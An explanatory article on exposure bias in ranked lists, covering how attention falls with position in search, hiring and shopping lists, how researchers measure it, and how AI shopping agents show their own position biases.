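# Exposure Bias in Ranked Lists: How Attention at the Top Turns Small Score Differences into Unequal Harm

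## What exposure bias in a ranked list is

Exposure bias in a ranked list is a mismatch between the attention an item gets because of its position and the attention its merits would justify. Search engines, online shops, job sites and news feeds all rank items in lists, and readers look mainly at the top. Two items of nearly equal merit can therefore get very different amounts of attention. When the lower places go mostly to one group of people or sellers, the whole group loses out. The term "exposure bias" also refers to two separate problems. Text generators learn from correct text but must later continue their own, and users of recommendation systems can react only to what the system showed them, which limits the data collected.

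LinkedIn, for example, sells employers a recruiting tool called Talent Search. A technology company in New York might use it to find people nearby who know Python and have three years of management experience. As Behzad, Devic and colleagues explain in *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (2026), the system first selects a pool of plausible candidates from all LinkedIn members. Machine-learned models then score each candidate by combining estimates of whether the person is qualified and whether they would respond to the recruiter. The system ranks candidates from highest score to lowest. LinkedIn said in 2019 that it then adjusts the ranking for gender balance. The recruiter sees 25 candidates per page.

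Suppose the recruiter reads the first few profiles, finds three people worth calling and stops. The person in thirtieth place may have scored only slightly lower, but gets nothing from this search and never learns it happened.

Some recruiters read much further. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) reports that recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, view about 106 CVs per job on average. But the database holds more than 180,000 CVs, so even these recruiters leave almost all of them unread.

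### Scores, positions and exposure

A score, or relevance, is the number a system gives each item to decide its place in the list, and it is often an estimated probability. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, use the standard interpretation, in which an applicant's relevance of 0.8 means that 80 percent of the employers who enter a given query would find the applicant relevant. Real systems estimate this figure from data, and the estimate can be wrong or carry over the prejudices of past employers.

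A ranking assigns each item to a position (Pitoura, Stefanidis and Koutrika, *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations*, 2021). Sorting by score keeps the items in order but discards the gaps between their scores, so the second-place candidate may trail the leader by a thousandth or by half.

Position bias is the effect of an item's place in a list on the attention or clicks it gets, apart from the item's quality. If two candidates swap places and nothing else about them changes, any resulting change in the attention each one gets is due to position bias. This bias comes from the people reading the list. Language models that read lists have a related bias toward options at certain places in their input, which *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) treats as a distinct problem.

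The attention curve quantifies position bias by giving, for each position j, the share v(j) of users who examine the item shown there. The curve starts high and falls at a rate that depends on the kind of list and must be measured.

Exposure is the attention an item can expect, given the curve and the positions in which the system shows the item. If an item always appears in third place, its exposure is simply v(3). Many systems vary the order from one search to the next, and then exposure is an average over positions. Writing P(i, j) for the probability that item i appears in position j of a list with n places:

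Exposure(i) = P(i, 1)·v(1) + P(i, 2)·v(2) + … + P(i, n)·v(n)

Exposure is thus an expectation over many readers. Any one recruiter may skip the first name or read to the bottom of the page.

Group exposure is the average exposure of the items in one group, such as women among the applicants or small firms among the sellers. The exposure ratio is one group's average exposure divided by another's, and it equals 1 when the two averages are equal.

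An average group rate also describes a whole group, but it ignores order. Examples are the group's mean score, the share of its members that a system selects, and the share who score above the median. Discrimination checks in hiring rely heavily on such rates. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US employment guidelines, a selection procedure looks suspect if one group's selection rate is less than 80 percent of the rate for the most favoured group. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* that this kind of rule fits ranking poorly, because software that matches candidates to jobs returns an ordered shortlist, while older fairness measures assume a separate yes or no for each person. A selection rate gives the first and last names on the shortlist equal weight, although a recruiter may never reach the last.

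In *Fairness in Information Access Systems*, Ekstrand, Das and colleagues (2022) use "bias" for a fact about a system, a systematic departure from some intended target, and "fairness" for the moral or legal judgement of that fact. Calling exposure biased therefore requires naming a target. Two are common. Under equal exposure, groups have the same average exposure, whatever their scores. Under merit-proportional exposure, a group's exposure is proportional to its average relevance, so a group with slightly lower scores gets slightly less attention.

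The second target depends on trusting the scores. In *Equity of Attention*, Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018) argue for a version that applies to individuals, assuming that the system's scores track true relevance. They accept the equal standard where the scores can't be trusted, for instance when someone suspects a bias in the ranking but cannot confidently correct it. They also accept it where relevance plays no part, as on a public information page listing election candidates. Singh and Joachims doubt that any single definition will suit every use.

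### The probability ranking principle

Most ranking systems sort by estimated relevance because of an argument from library science called the probability ranking principle. According to the full statement in the textbook chapter *Probabilistic Retrieval*, if a system lists documents in decreasing order of their probability of relevance to the person making the request, and estimates those probabilities as well as its data allow, then "the overall effectiveness of the system to its user" will be the best those data permit. The classic paper on the principle is Robertson (1977), *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR* (information retrieval). Robertson credited the idea to W. S. Cooper, who also raised doubts about it.

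Ordering items from most to least relevant maximizes a list's value to its readers, if that value is the sum, over all positions, of the attention at each position times the relevance of the item placed there. Whenever a less relevant item stands above a more relevant one, swapping the two raises the sum by the difference in attention between the two positions times the difference in relevance between the two items. Repeating these swaps until no such pair remains puts the whole list in order of relevance. The argument works for any attention curve that falls from top to bottom, so a designer can use this ordering without knowing how steep the curve is.

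The principle has limits even as a guide to the reader's interest. It treats each document's relevance as independent of the others, which fails when reading one document makes the next redundant. Robertson showed that the principle can be justified only under certain assumptions. It also applies to one query at a time and assumes accurate probabilities, which nobody has. It is still the most popular guide for building ranking systems, according to *Fair ranking* (Patro, Porcaro and colleagues, 2022), and designers often estimate relevance from users' click rates.

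The sum counts only what the reader gains, but people and sellers, unlike library books, also have a stake in where they are ranked. An applicant may depend on their place in the list for an interview, and a shopkeeper for a sale. If the two items being swapped are applicants with almost identical scores, the reader gains very little from having the higher-scoring one first, because the gain is proportional to the difference in relevance. For the applicants, the swap transfers the whole difference in attention between the two places from one to the other. Because the principle takes only the reader's gain into account, it always puts the same applicant first. Singh and Joachims illustrate this with six applicants for a software job whose scores lie within a few hundredths of one another.

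Attention can be out of proportion to relevance even when the scores are correct. Biega and colleagues trace this mismatch to position, which affects attention but not relevance. For example, if relevance falls by equal amounts down a list while attention shrinks by a constant factor at each step, no single order can give every item attention in proportion to its relevance. If the system shows the same order to many people, the same items get less than their proportional share of attention each time.

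### From score to outcome and back to score

Exposure bias builds up over a sequence of steps, and each step can widen or narrow the gap between groups:

1. The system scores the items.
2. It sorts them into an order.
3. Readers divide their attention according to that order.
4. Over many searches, each item and each group accumulates exposure.
5. Exposure leads to an outcome, such as a click, a sale or an interview.
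6. The system learns from the outcomes and adjusts the next scores.

More exposure gives a person a better chance of a good outcome, but how much better depends on who is looking and when. Singh and Joachims use a simple model in which the chance of a click equals the chance that a reader examines the item times the chance that the item is relevant. Patro and colleagues warn that exposure does not always bring benefit. An employer who discriminates may see a candidate and still reject them, and a job seeker gains nothing from reaching the top of the list after the employer has filled the post.

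The last step turns the sequence into a loop because, as Patro and colleagues note, early clicks and sales can raise an item's estimated relevance and so lift its later positions. Zhao and Wei (2026) explain in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of hiring software, that such data are hard to interpret because clicks and applications reflect how visible an option was, how much someone wanted it and how well the person fitted the job. For example, Kaya and Bogers report that the Jobindex portal trained its recommendation system on the replies of candidates whom recruiters had contacted. Candidates whom no recruiter contacts send no replies, so the system has no data to learn from about them.

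### Lost opportunity and skewed representation

Ekstrand and colleagues distinguish three groups involved in a ranked list: the consumers who read it, the providers whose work or services appear in it, and the subjects whom the items depict or describe. One person can change roles. An employer, for example, is a consumer when searching for candidates and a provider when job seekers browse its vacancies. Exposure bias can hurt providers and subjects in different ways.

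Lost opportunity harms providers. For example, the applicant in thirtieth place misses an interview because the recruiter stopped reading. Only one applicant can be first in a list, so when one moves up, another must move down. A recruiter who dislikes the list can search again with other words, but an applicant who is ranked low can only wait for the next suitable search.

Skewed representation harms subjects, as well as readers who assume the list reflects the world. The usual example is an image search for "CEO" that returns almost only men. The women missing from the page may not lose income, but people who see the results get a false idea of who runs companies or who could. Singh and Joachims observe that the probability ranking principle can produce such a page even when searchers' preferences match the real share of women among chief executives. If most searchers have a man in mind,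 every picture of a man can outscore every picture of a woman, and men fill the first page even though a minority of searchers wanted something else.

The right result is also less clear for the image search than for the applicants, whose scores at least suggest a target. Ekstrand and colleagues ask whether the pictures should reflect the heads of the 500 largest US companies, all chief executives, or the general population, and each choice would give a different page of results.

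The two harms can occur together. Minority candidates who rarely appear near the top of a recruiter's lists miss interviews, and the recruiter may also wrongly conclude that few such candidates exist. But a remedy for one harm may do little for the other. If two equally good applicants each rank first in half of the searches, neither loses over time. Alternating the order works less well for the pictures of chief executives, because a student who searches once sees only one page, and showing someone else a more balanced page does not correct that student's impression.

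## How human attention falls from the top of a list down

On desktop computers, about 35 percent of clicks on Google's unpaid results went to the first one, and the ten results on page one together got about 95 percent. The first result on page two got about 1 percent. These figures come from the European Commission's *Antitrust* (2017), a press release announcing a fine against Google for favouring its own shopping service.

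Lower results get fewer clicks both because fewer people look at them and because they are usually less relevant, since search engines are designed to put the best results first. Clicks alone therefore don't show how steeply attention falls down the page.

The most common way to separate the two is the click model that Singh and Joachims use, known as the examination model:

P(click) = P(examined) × P(relevant)

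The chance that a person examines an item depends only on the item's position j, so it equals v(j) on the attention curve. The chance that the item is relevant depends only on the item and the person searching.

Suppose a website always lists plumber A first and plumber B second. Every customer looks at the first listing, and 60 percent look at the second. Plumber A suits 40 percent of customers and plumber B suits 30 percent. Plumber A gets a click from 40 percent of customers, and plumber B from 0.6 × 0.3, or 18 percent. Someone with only the click data would divide 18 by 40 and conclude that the second listing gets 45 percent as much attention as the first, when it actually gets 60 percent.

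*Position Bias in Features* (Demsyn-Jones, 2024) explains that raw clicks exaggerate position bias whenever a ranking tends to put more relevant items first. Attention and relevance then both fall down the list, and the click rate is the product of the two. To measure attention properly, researchers have to track people's eye movements or show the same items in different positions.

### Eye tracking

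An eye tracker uses a camera to record where on a screen a person is looking, so it can detect attention that never leads to a click. An early eye-tracking study, *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005), had 34 Cornell undergraduates answer ten questions using Google. Half of the questions called for a particular web page, such as the homepage of a dude ranch, and half for a fact, such as the location of New York's tallest mountain. The researchers obtained usable eye data from 29 students and counted their fixations, the pauses of about 200 to 300 milliseconds during which the eye takes in most of its information.

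The students looked at the first two results almost equally often, usually within their first few fixations. Attention fell faster after the second result and dropped again after about the sixth, where the visible part of the page usually ended. The results below that point got fairly equal attention, which suggests that students who scrolled tended to look at most of them.

On average the students read from top to bottom, but many compared the top result with its neighbours before choosing it. Before clicking on the first result, they had already looked at the second in 57 percent of cases, the third in 30 percent and the fifth in 9 percent.

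Eye tracking has drawbacks as a measure of exposure. People can look at a result without considering it, and the equipment makes mistakes. In about 9 percent of clicks on the first result, it had not recorded the person looking at that result. Laboratory studies also tend to be small.

The students looked at the second result nearly as often as the first but clicked on the first far more. Perhaps the first result was usually better, or the students trusted Google to have put the best result on top. Eye tracking could not separate these explanations, so Joachims and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they changed the order of the results.

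### Moving the same results

For this experiment, Joachims and colleagues recruited 22 more students and got usable eye data from 16. A program between the students' browsers and Google altered the results before they appeared. Six students saw Google's normal order, five saw the top two results swapped, and five saw the whole page reversed. None of them suspected any manipulation. Separate judges ranked the results by how promising they looked.

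In the swapped condition, the judges preferred the second result on 36 of the pages. On those pages, students clicked only the first result ten times and only the second seven times. When the judges preferred the first result, the split was fifteen to one. Relevance mattered, but students favoured the top result even when the judges thought it less relevant. Joachims and colleagues call this trust bias.

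These numbers are small, and the ten-to-seven split comes from five people's choices. When two judges each preferred one result over another, they disagreed about 17 percent of the time, so some of the second results judged better may not have been. But students who saw Google's normal order behaved similarly. When the judges preferred the second result, these students clicked the first result alone five times and the second alone twice.

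Reversing the order of the results showed that position does not completely override relevance. Students looked at more results and clicked lower down, at an average position of 4.03 compared with 2.66 in the normal order. They also clicked less often, 0.64 times per query compared with 0.80.

The European Commission used much more data in the Google case, including experiments on how visibility affects clicks. It reported that moving the first result to third place cut its clicks by about half. Since the result stayed the same, its quality cannot explain the loss. If the examination model holds exactly, third place gets about half the attention of first place. If searchers also trust the top result more, part of the drop comes from lost trust and the rest from lost attention.

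A company that runs a ranked list can make such comparisons continuously. Thumbtack is an online marketplace where customers look for professionals such as plumbers and wedding planners. *Measurement and Applications of Position Bias in a Marketplace Search Engine* (Demsyn-Jones, 2022) describes how the company swapped pairs of professionals in half of its search traffic. For each search, a program picked one of eleven pairs of positions at random. Ten of the pairs were neighbours, from first and second place down to tenth and eleventh, and the last pair was eleventh and nineteenth. Thumbtack counted how often customers contacted the professionals in each position.

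The calculation works by giving both positions the same mix of professionals. In the plumber example, 40 percent of customers click on A when A is listed first and 24 percent when A is listed second. For B, the figures are 30 and 18 percent. The averages are 35 percent for first place and 21 percent for second. Dividing 21 by 35 gives the correct figure, 60 percent, because the plumbers' relevance cancels out. Multiplying the ratios for neighbouring positions then gives the curve for the rest of the list. If second place gets 60 percent as much attention as first, and third gets 70 percent as much as second, third gets 42 percent as much as first.

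Thumbtack found that attention dropped sharply over the first few positions and then levelled off, with little difference between eleventh and nineteenth place. The drop was much smaller than the company had estimated from earlier data collected without random swaps. Thumbtack had therefore been giving low-ranked professionals too much credit for each contact and high-ranked professionals too little.

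The share of visitors who contacted anyone was 0.47 percent lower in the half of the traffic with swaps, a difference small enough that chance might explain it.

### Random order, clicks and purchases

The most direct way to measure the effect of position is to shuffle the whole list. The travel site Expedia did this for about a third of the 166,036 hotel searches in a data set covering November 2012 to June 2013. Ursu (2016) used these data in *The Power of Rankings* to study how position affects clicks and bookings.

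Hotels near the top got more clicks even when they were placed there at random. Hotels in the first five positions had a click rate about 6.2 percentage points higher than those in position 21 or lower. The advantage was 2.7 points for positions 6 to 10, 1.4 for 11 to 15 and 0.8 for 16 to 20. More than half of the total decline came between the first five positions and the next five.

Once people had clicked on a hotel, however, its position made no measurable difference to whether they booked it. Position still affected bookings overall, because hotels near the top got more clicks.

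Greminger (2022), in *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives*, used the same data to estimate how position affects clicks and bookings. Moving a hotel up thirteen places, from the middle of an average list to the top, raised its click rate by 1.82 percentage points, or about 40 percent of the average rate. It raised the chance of a booking by 0.104 points, or about 38 percent of the average. A hotel low in the list therefore loses about the same proportion of bookings as of clicks, as one would expect if position affects bookings only through clicks.

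In Expedia's normal ranking, hotels near the top got more clicks, and a larger share of those clicks led to bookings. The random lists suggest that the extra bookings per click came from the quality of the hotels Expedia had placed at the top. An analyst with only the normal-ranking data might instead conclude that a high position persuades people to buy.

Ursu also investigated why people clicked less on hotels lower in the list. Expedia often reserved certain positions, such as the fifth, for discount offers that did not name the hotel. An offer in fifth place pushed the next hotel down to sixth without changing the order of the hotels. People clicked less on hotels pushed down this way. Ursu concluded that the effort of looking further down the list mattered, independently of any belief that lower hotels were worse. The dissertation put the average cost of one position at $2.64, and the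 2018 journal version of *The Power of Rankings* at $1.92.

This explanation differs from that of Joachims and colleagues, who found that Google users trusted the search engine's ranking, but both may be right. Hotel lists show prices and star ratings, so shoppers may rely less on the site's ranking than people choosing between short descriptions of web pages.

The Expedia data include only searches with at least one click, so people who looked at the list and left are missing. The data also overrepresent searches that ended in a booking. Ursu argues that comparisons between positions remain valid, but the absolute rates do not describe all Expedia visitors.

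Shuffling can also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. Demsyn-Jones points out that visitors who notice a senseless order may stop trusting it and read the list differently. If so, random lists would understate the position bias of a normal list. Thumbtack swapped only one pair of results at a time, both to avoid this problem and because full shuffling would have given its customers visibly worse results.

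### The examination model and the cascade model

In the examination model, the third result gets the same attention whether the two above it are excellent or useless. The cascade model drops this assumption. A user reads from the top, considers each result in turn and stops at the first relevant one. If r(1), r(2) and so on are the relevance of the results in each position, the chance that the user gets as far as position j is:

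P(examined at j) = (1 − r(1)) × (1 − r(2)) × … × (1 − r(j − 1))

Suppose the first two results each have a relevance of 0.3. The chance that a user reaches the third is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 percent. If the first result has a relevance of 0.8 instead, the chance falls to 0.2 × 0.7, or 14 percent. An applicant in third place would then get less attention because the top applicant was stronger, even though both stayed in the same positions.

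*An experimental comparison of click position-bias models* (Craswell et al., 2008) tested four explanations of position bias, including the cascade model, by changing the order of results on a major search engine and collecting a large number of clicks. The cascade model fit the clicks best for the top positions.

Thumbtack's customers, however, often didn't follow the model. Some contacted nobody but left before reaching the end of the list. Others contacted several professionals, although in the model a customer stops after contacting one. Some scrolled back up. Among customers who contacted exactly two professionals from the same list, about 30 percent contacted the lower-ranked one first. The Google users in the eye-tracking study also departed from the model when they looked at the second result before clicking on the first.

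The difference is probably due to what people want from the list. Someone looking for a particular web page can stop once they find it, while someone choosing a plumber has reason to compare several and perhaps contact a second as a backup.

Later models relax the cascade model's assumptions. In the user browsing model, people can skip results and click on several, and they are more likely to give up when relevant results are further apart. In the dynamic Bayesian network model, people examine every result on the way down, may click on several, and stop after one that satisfies them. Both models still assume that people only move down the list, so neither fits all of Thumbtack's data.

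Greminger uses a model that lets people return to earlier results. A hotel shopper first sees only the top of the list and repeatedly chooses whether to scroll further, open the page of a hotel already on the screen, book a hotel or leave. Scrolling and opening pages both take effort. Shoppers never consider hotels they don't scroll to, however good those hotels are. Greminger found that this model explained the effect of position on bookings better than models in which shoppers see the whole list at once.

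The examination model multiplies attention by relevance, so it predicts that a better position brings more extra clicks to an item that many people would want. The hotel data show this pattern. Greminger found that more attractive hotels gained more from each step up the list, as did cheaper hotels when other features were equal. The gain was 0.19 percentage points per position for a hotel near the cheap end of the price range and less than 0.07 points for one near the expensive end. *Examining the Impact of Ranking on Consumer Behavior and Search Engine Revenue*, which combines about a million sessions on the travel site Travelocity with randomised experiments, also reports that a poor position hurts higher-class hotels more. The same loss of attention can therefore harm a strong candidate more than a weak one.

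The model does less well when people trust the ranking. Demsyn-Jones looked at Thumbtack searches in which at least ten professionals had appeared fully on the customer's screen. Contacts fell faster down the list than Thumbtack's own estimate of quality did, whereas contact rates should have varied only with quality if customers had examined all ten. Customers may have scrolled past some professionals without considering them, or they may have considered everyone and still favoured those at the top.

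An attention curve estimated from clicks can therefore reflect trust as well as attention. Thumbtack adopted the examination model anyway because it was simple and fitted most of its customers' behaviour. Exposure calculations usually rely on it too, since they assign each position a fixed amount of attention. If people read as the cascade model describes, the calculation also needs the relevance of every item higher up.

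### Search pages with an AI summary

Since the early eye-tracking studies, search engines have begun placing AI-written summaries above their links. Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026), in *An Eye Tracking Study*, tested how people divide their attention on these pages. In November and December 2025, 36 participants each completed ten search tasks in a laboratory at RMIT University in Melbourne.

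For each task, participants read a short story that gave them a reason to search. In one story, they donated to charity and wanted to know how much the average American gave each year. They then clicked a link that opened a copy of a Google results page for a query the researchers had chosen. The page had an AI summary at the top and ten ordinary links below. Participants could open the links and take as long as they liked.

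On average, participants spent about 46 seconds per task looking at the results page. They spent 27.3 seconds on the AI summary and 14.8 seconds on all ten links together, although the links contained 2.8 times as many words.

Allawati and colleagues divided the viewing time for each part of the page by its word count to allow for differences in length. They compared their results with those of Wu and colleagues, who in 2020 tracked people's eyes on pages with and without a short direct answer above the links. The table gives the time per word and the share of total viewing time for each part of the page. The last column is from the pages with links only.

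| Part of the page | Participants | Time per word (milliseconds) | Share of viewing time | Share on a page with links only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summary | 36 | 170.4 | 59% | – |
| Link 1 | 36 | 99.5 | 9% | 31% |
| Link 2 | 35 | 70.0 | 6% | 21% |
| Link 3 | 35 | 55.1 | 4% | 16% |
| Link 4 | 34 | 47.5 | 3% | 11% |
| Link 5 | 30 | 48.4 | 2% | 7% |
| Link 6 | 30 | 42.0 | 2% | 6% |
| Link 7 | 31 | 35.9 | 2% | 4% |
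| Link 8 | 29 | 46.9 | 1% | 2% |
| Link 9 | 28 | 54.4 | 1% | 1% |
| Link 10 | 25 | 45.4 | 1% | 1% |

Time per word fell by nearly two thirds from the first link to the seventh, then rose a little. Fewer participants contributed to the averages for the lower links, presumably because the others had not looked that far. Those who did may have been more thorough readers, so the rise may not mean that the lower links attracted more interest.

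On the page with an AI summary, the first link got 9 percent of viewing time, about as much as the fourth or fifth link got on the page with only links. Of the time people spent on links, the first received about 29 percent with the summary and 31 percent without it. The summary seems to have taken attention from the whole list while leaving each link's share of the remaining attention roughly the same. Allawati and colleagues caution that the two studies used different pages and participants.

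Participants also spent about four times as long looking at the part of the page visible without scrolling as at everything below it, although this part made up only 44 percent of the page. Each fixation lasted about 232 milliseconds in both parts, so the extra time came from people making many more fixations in the upper part. The AI summary was in the upper part, so its content accounts for some of this difference.

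The experiment cannot show how much of the attention to the summary came from its position, because the researchers always put it at the top. They suspect that its content mattered too. They note that in an earlier eye-tracking study by Buscher and colleagues, people looked most at the first search result even though advertisements appeared above it. Being at the top does not guarantee attention if people expect the content to be of little use.

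The sample was small, about three quarters of the participants were 28 or younger, and all had university degrees. They could not change the query or search again, as they might have done at home. The researchers also removed the reference links that normally appear in Google's summaries, because the links caused problems for the eye-tracking equipment, so participants could not go from a claim to its source. With the links in place, some might have left the summary sooner, or spent longer on it checking sources.

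### Why the curve differs from list to list

Screen size affects how steeply attention falls. The European Commission found that position had an even stronger effect on mobile phones than on desktop computers, and attributed this to the smaller screen.

The layout can also make the decline uneven. On Thumbtack, the tenth professional, at the bottom of the first page, got slightly more attention than the ninth. The eleventh, at the top of the next page, got far fewer contacts than the tenth. Thumbtack also measured position bias separately for different parts of its website, including one that showed three professionals side by side, with no top or bottom.

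Attention also depends on the task. Allawati and colleagues sorted their tasks by the kind of thinking required. Participants looking for a simple fact spent 32.9 seconds on the AI summary and 13.5 seconds on the links. When they needed to understand a topic, they spent 25.9 and 18.5 seconds, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. This comparison is tentative because the study did not use equal numbers of each kind of task. Reading for work can differ even more from a quick web search. The recruiters at Jobindex, for example, go far beyond the point where most Google users stop.

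People's trust in a ranking may change as they use it. Demsyn-Jones suggests that visitors form expectations about how well a list is ordered and adjust how they read it. If so, a company that improves its ranking could strengthen position bias, because users would learn that they can safely ignore the lower results. But trust alone does not determine where people look. Of the 33 participants who answered Allawati and colleagues' questions about trust, 15 trusted the ordinary results more and 12 trusted the AI summary more, yet participants as a whole spent much more time on the summary.

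No single attention curve fits every list, so borrowing one from another list can produce large errors. On Wu and colleagues' pages with links only, the third link got about half as much viewing time as the first, but only a quarter as much when the page had a direct answer at the top. An auditor who applied the links-only curve to the page with a direct answer would overestimate the third link's exposure relative to the first by a factor of two.

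## How AI agents respond to the order of a list

An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that can search, compare options and act for its user. When someone asks an agent to buy a kettle or shortlist applicants, the agent reads the list and the person may see only its choice. The agent's response to the list's order then replaces the person's attention. A seller in eighth place depends on how often the agent picks the eighth item, rather than on how many shoppers scroll that far.

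Millions of people may use the same model. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) cites Amazon's figure of 250 million customers who have used its shopping assistant, Rufus. Human shoppers vary, and a few read to the end of the list, so low-ranked sellers still reach somebody. A model responds to order in the same way for every user, so if the shop also shows everyone the same order, the same sellers gain each time.

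Affonso simulated a market in which an AI agent chose products, the platform could learn to rank sellers by payment instead of quality, and sellers could learn to write more persuasive descriptions. When both the platform and the sellers did so, consumer surplus (the quality of the chosen product minus its price) fell by 37.1 percent. It fell by 29.4 percent when the agent's only bias was toward certain positions. The simulated agent was a formula with biases set from earlier studies, so these figures illustrate what could happen and do not measure a real model's behavior.

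### Moving products around a page

Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues built a mock online shop to test real models in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* In August 2025, they showed each agent screenshots of eight products in two rows of four and told it to buy one that would suit a typical person. They shuffled the products before each choice and randomly varied prices, ratings, review counts and tags such as "Sponsored". Each model made between 3,700 and 4,000 choices, enough to estimate how much each position on the page affected a product's chance of being chosen.

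The table shows what those estimates imply for eight identical products. Without position bias, each place would get 12.5 percent of the choices and the top row would get half.

| Model | Top row in total | Most favoured place | Least favoured place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77% | Top row, second column (27%) | Bottom row, first column (3%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 74% | Top row, first column (37%) | Bottom row, last three columns (4% each) |
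| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59% | Top row, third column (20%) | Bottom row, second column (6%) |

All three models favoured the top row, but the best position within it varied by model. The top left corner, where an English reader would start, was by far the best position for GPT-4.1 but slightly worse than chance for Claude Sonnet 4.

A seller who moved from the bottom row to the top row could raise the price by 113 percent and still sell as often to Claude Sonnet 4. The figure was 91 percent for GPT-4.1 and 17 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

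The bias persisted when the researchers gave the agents the same kind of list as plain text, so it did not come from reading screenshots. Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the first of eight identical products 7.5 times as often as the last, and GPT-4.1 would choose it 2.9 times as often. Gemini 2.5 Flash would choose the third product most often, at twice the rate of the last. When the agents worked from screenshots, telling them to ignore position made no statistically significant difference to the position effects for Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, and it reduced the top row's share for Gemini 2.5 Flash only from 66 to 60 percent.

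During the study, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the finished one. Among identical products, the preview version would choose from the bottom row 52 percent of the time, while the finished version would choose from the top row 64 percent of the time. After the switch, the average seller in the bottom row would have sold about 31 percent less to this model, even though the product, price and page stayed the same. The finished version's preference for the top row also grew, from 59 percent in August to 66 percent when Besbes and colleagues repeated the test in late September.

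### When two products are nearly equal

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, used a simpler test in which an agent had to recommend one of two products matched on price, rating and specifications. In most trials, one description ended with a sales phrase such as "Only a few left in stock." The researchers put the product with the phrase first in exactly half of the trials, so an agent without position bias would choose the first option 50 percent of the time.

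GPT-4o chose the first option in 56.3 percent of 14,976 trials. The rate differed greatly between strong and weak sales phrases, and was about 65 percent when the phrase had little influence on the agent. In a separate test with identical products at the same price and no sales phrase, every model almost always chose the first option.

Position matters most when little else separates the options, which is also when sorting by score helps the reader least. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites two studies of multiple-choice questions that are consistent with this. One suggests that models become sensitive to order when they are unsure between their top two or three answers. The other tested four commercial models and could detect position bias only on material where they were right about 60 to 95 percent of the time. Above that range, the models got almost everything right in any order.

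Buecheler and colleagues also raised the price of the first product until the agent switched to the second. The models that were highly sensitive to price switched after an increase of at most 3.2 percent. GPT-4o mini switched at 14 percent, and two small models, Nova Micro and Llama-3.1-8B, switched only after an increase of more than 80 percent. Llama-3.1-8B chose the first option in about 97 percent of trials, whatever the descriptions contained.

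The 3 percent premium is much smaller than the 91 and 113 percent in the mock shop, probably because the two products here differed only in price, so a small discount was enough to decide the choice. In the mock shop, price competed with brand, ratings and reviews, and a seller needed a much larger discount to make up for a bad position.

### List position and response order

An agent may also receive its options one at a time, as sellers reply to its messages. In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a simulated market, customers' agents searched for restaurants or building contractors, wrote to some of them and received proposals from the businesses' agents. The researchers tested the order of the search results separately from the order in which proposals arrived.

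The search results listed three identical businesses, and only their positions changed. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the business in each position about equally often. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, chose the third-listed business 57.1 percent of the time for restaurants and 66.7 percent for contractors.

The order of proposals had a far stronger effect. Agents accepted the first proposal between 60 and 100 percent of the time, depending on the model and the type of business. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 100 percent in some conditions. GPT-4.1 had the weakest preference, but when hiring contractors it still accepted the first proposal 60 percent of the time and the third 13.3 percent.

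These agents behaved much like readers in the cascade model, who stop at the first acceptable result. When agents choose this way, a restaurant gains more by answering quickly than by improving its menu or prices. An auditor who examined only the search results would have found no bias in Claude Sonnet 4.5, although slower businesses got almost nothing from it.

The marketplace agents' even choices among search results seem to conflict with those in the mock shop, where GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both clearly favoured certain positions. List length may explain part of the difference. The mock shop listed eight products and the marketplace listed three, and *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that models' answers to multiple-choice questions concentrate on the earlier options as the number of options grows. The marketplace agents could also write to a business before deciding, so they could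 use information other than its position in the list.

### Differences from human readers

Studies of web search, hotels and plumbers over many years consistently found that people prefer the top of a list, although the strength of that preference varied. An AI agent, however, may favour the first, third or last position, and a software update can change this overnight. A seller who has paid for a good position may then lose the advantage it gave.

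It is unclear whether agents are more or less biased than people. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared 7,000 shopping sessions by five language models with data on human shoppers. The agents inspected more listings than people did, and a low rank did less to reduce a listing's chance of being inspected. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found that most language models in simulated music markets also had a much weaker preference for early positions than people. But the MIT Media Lab tested 17 shopping agents in more than 80,000 experiments and found that order, ratings, prices and persuasive phrases strongly influenced their choices, and that people were far less sensitive to such signals. That comparison combines all four influences, so people may still have been more sensitive to order alone.

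Wadi and Ma also found that agents were less likely to inspect listings in the middle of the list than those at the top or the end. They did not find this pattern in people. Language models often make less use of material in the middle of a long text, which may explain the pattern.

Position bias depends on the choice of model and also on how much reasoning the model does before answering, which many models let the user set. Wadi and Ma found that position affected the final choice mainly when this setting was low, and that raising it reduced the disadvantage of middle listings in every model that had one. A customer using a cheaper, faster setting could therefore get more position bias than another customer of the same company, and probably would.

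### Results on newer models

Most of the models in these experiments are now old. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 2025. Buecheler and colleagues published in October 2026 but took their main results from GPT-4o.

Some newer models still show the bias. Besbes and colleagues later added Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview to their tests and again found that position effects differed from model to model. *DiSCo* (2026) gave models questions with four possible answers, each supported by a fact, and rotated the order of the facts. GPT-5.4 Nano chose the answer supported by the first fact 42 percent of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 28 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance.

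*Seeing Like a Shopper* (November 2026) tested models including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna on pictures of shelves, varying the products' positions and the letters that labelled them. For the commercially hosted models, predictions that accounted for position and letter typically gave the model's actual choice a probability 13 to 76 percent higher than predictions based on the products alone. Order and labelling therefore still influence these models, though the products matter too.

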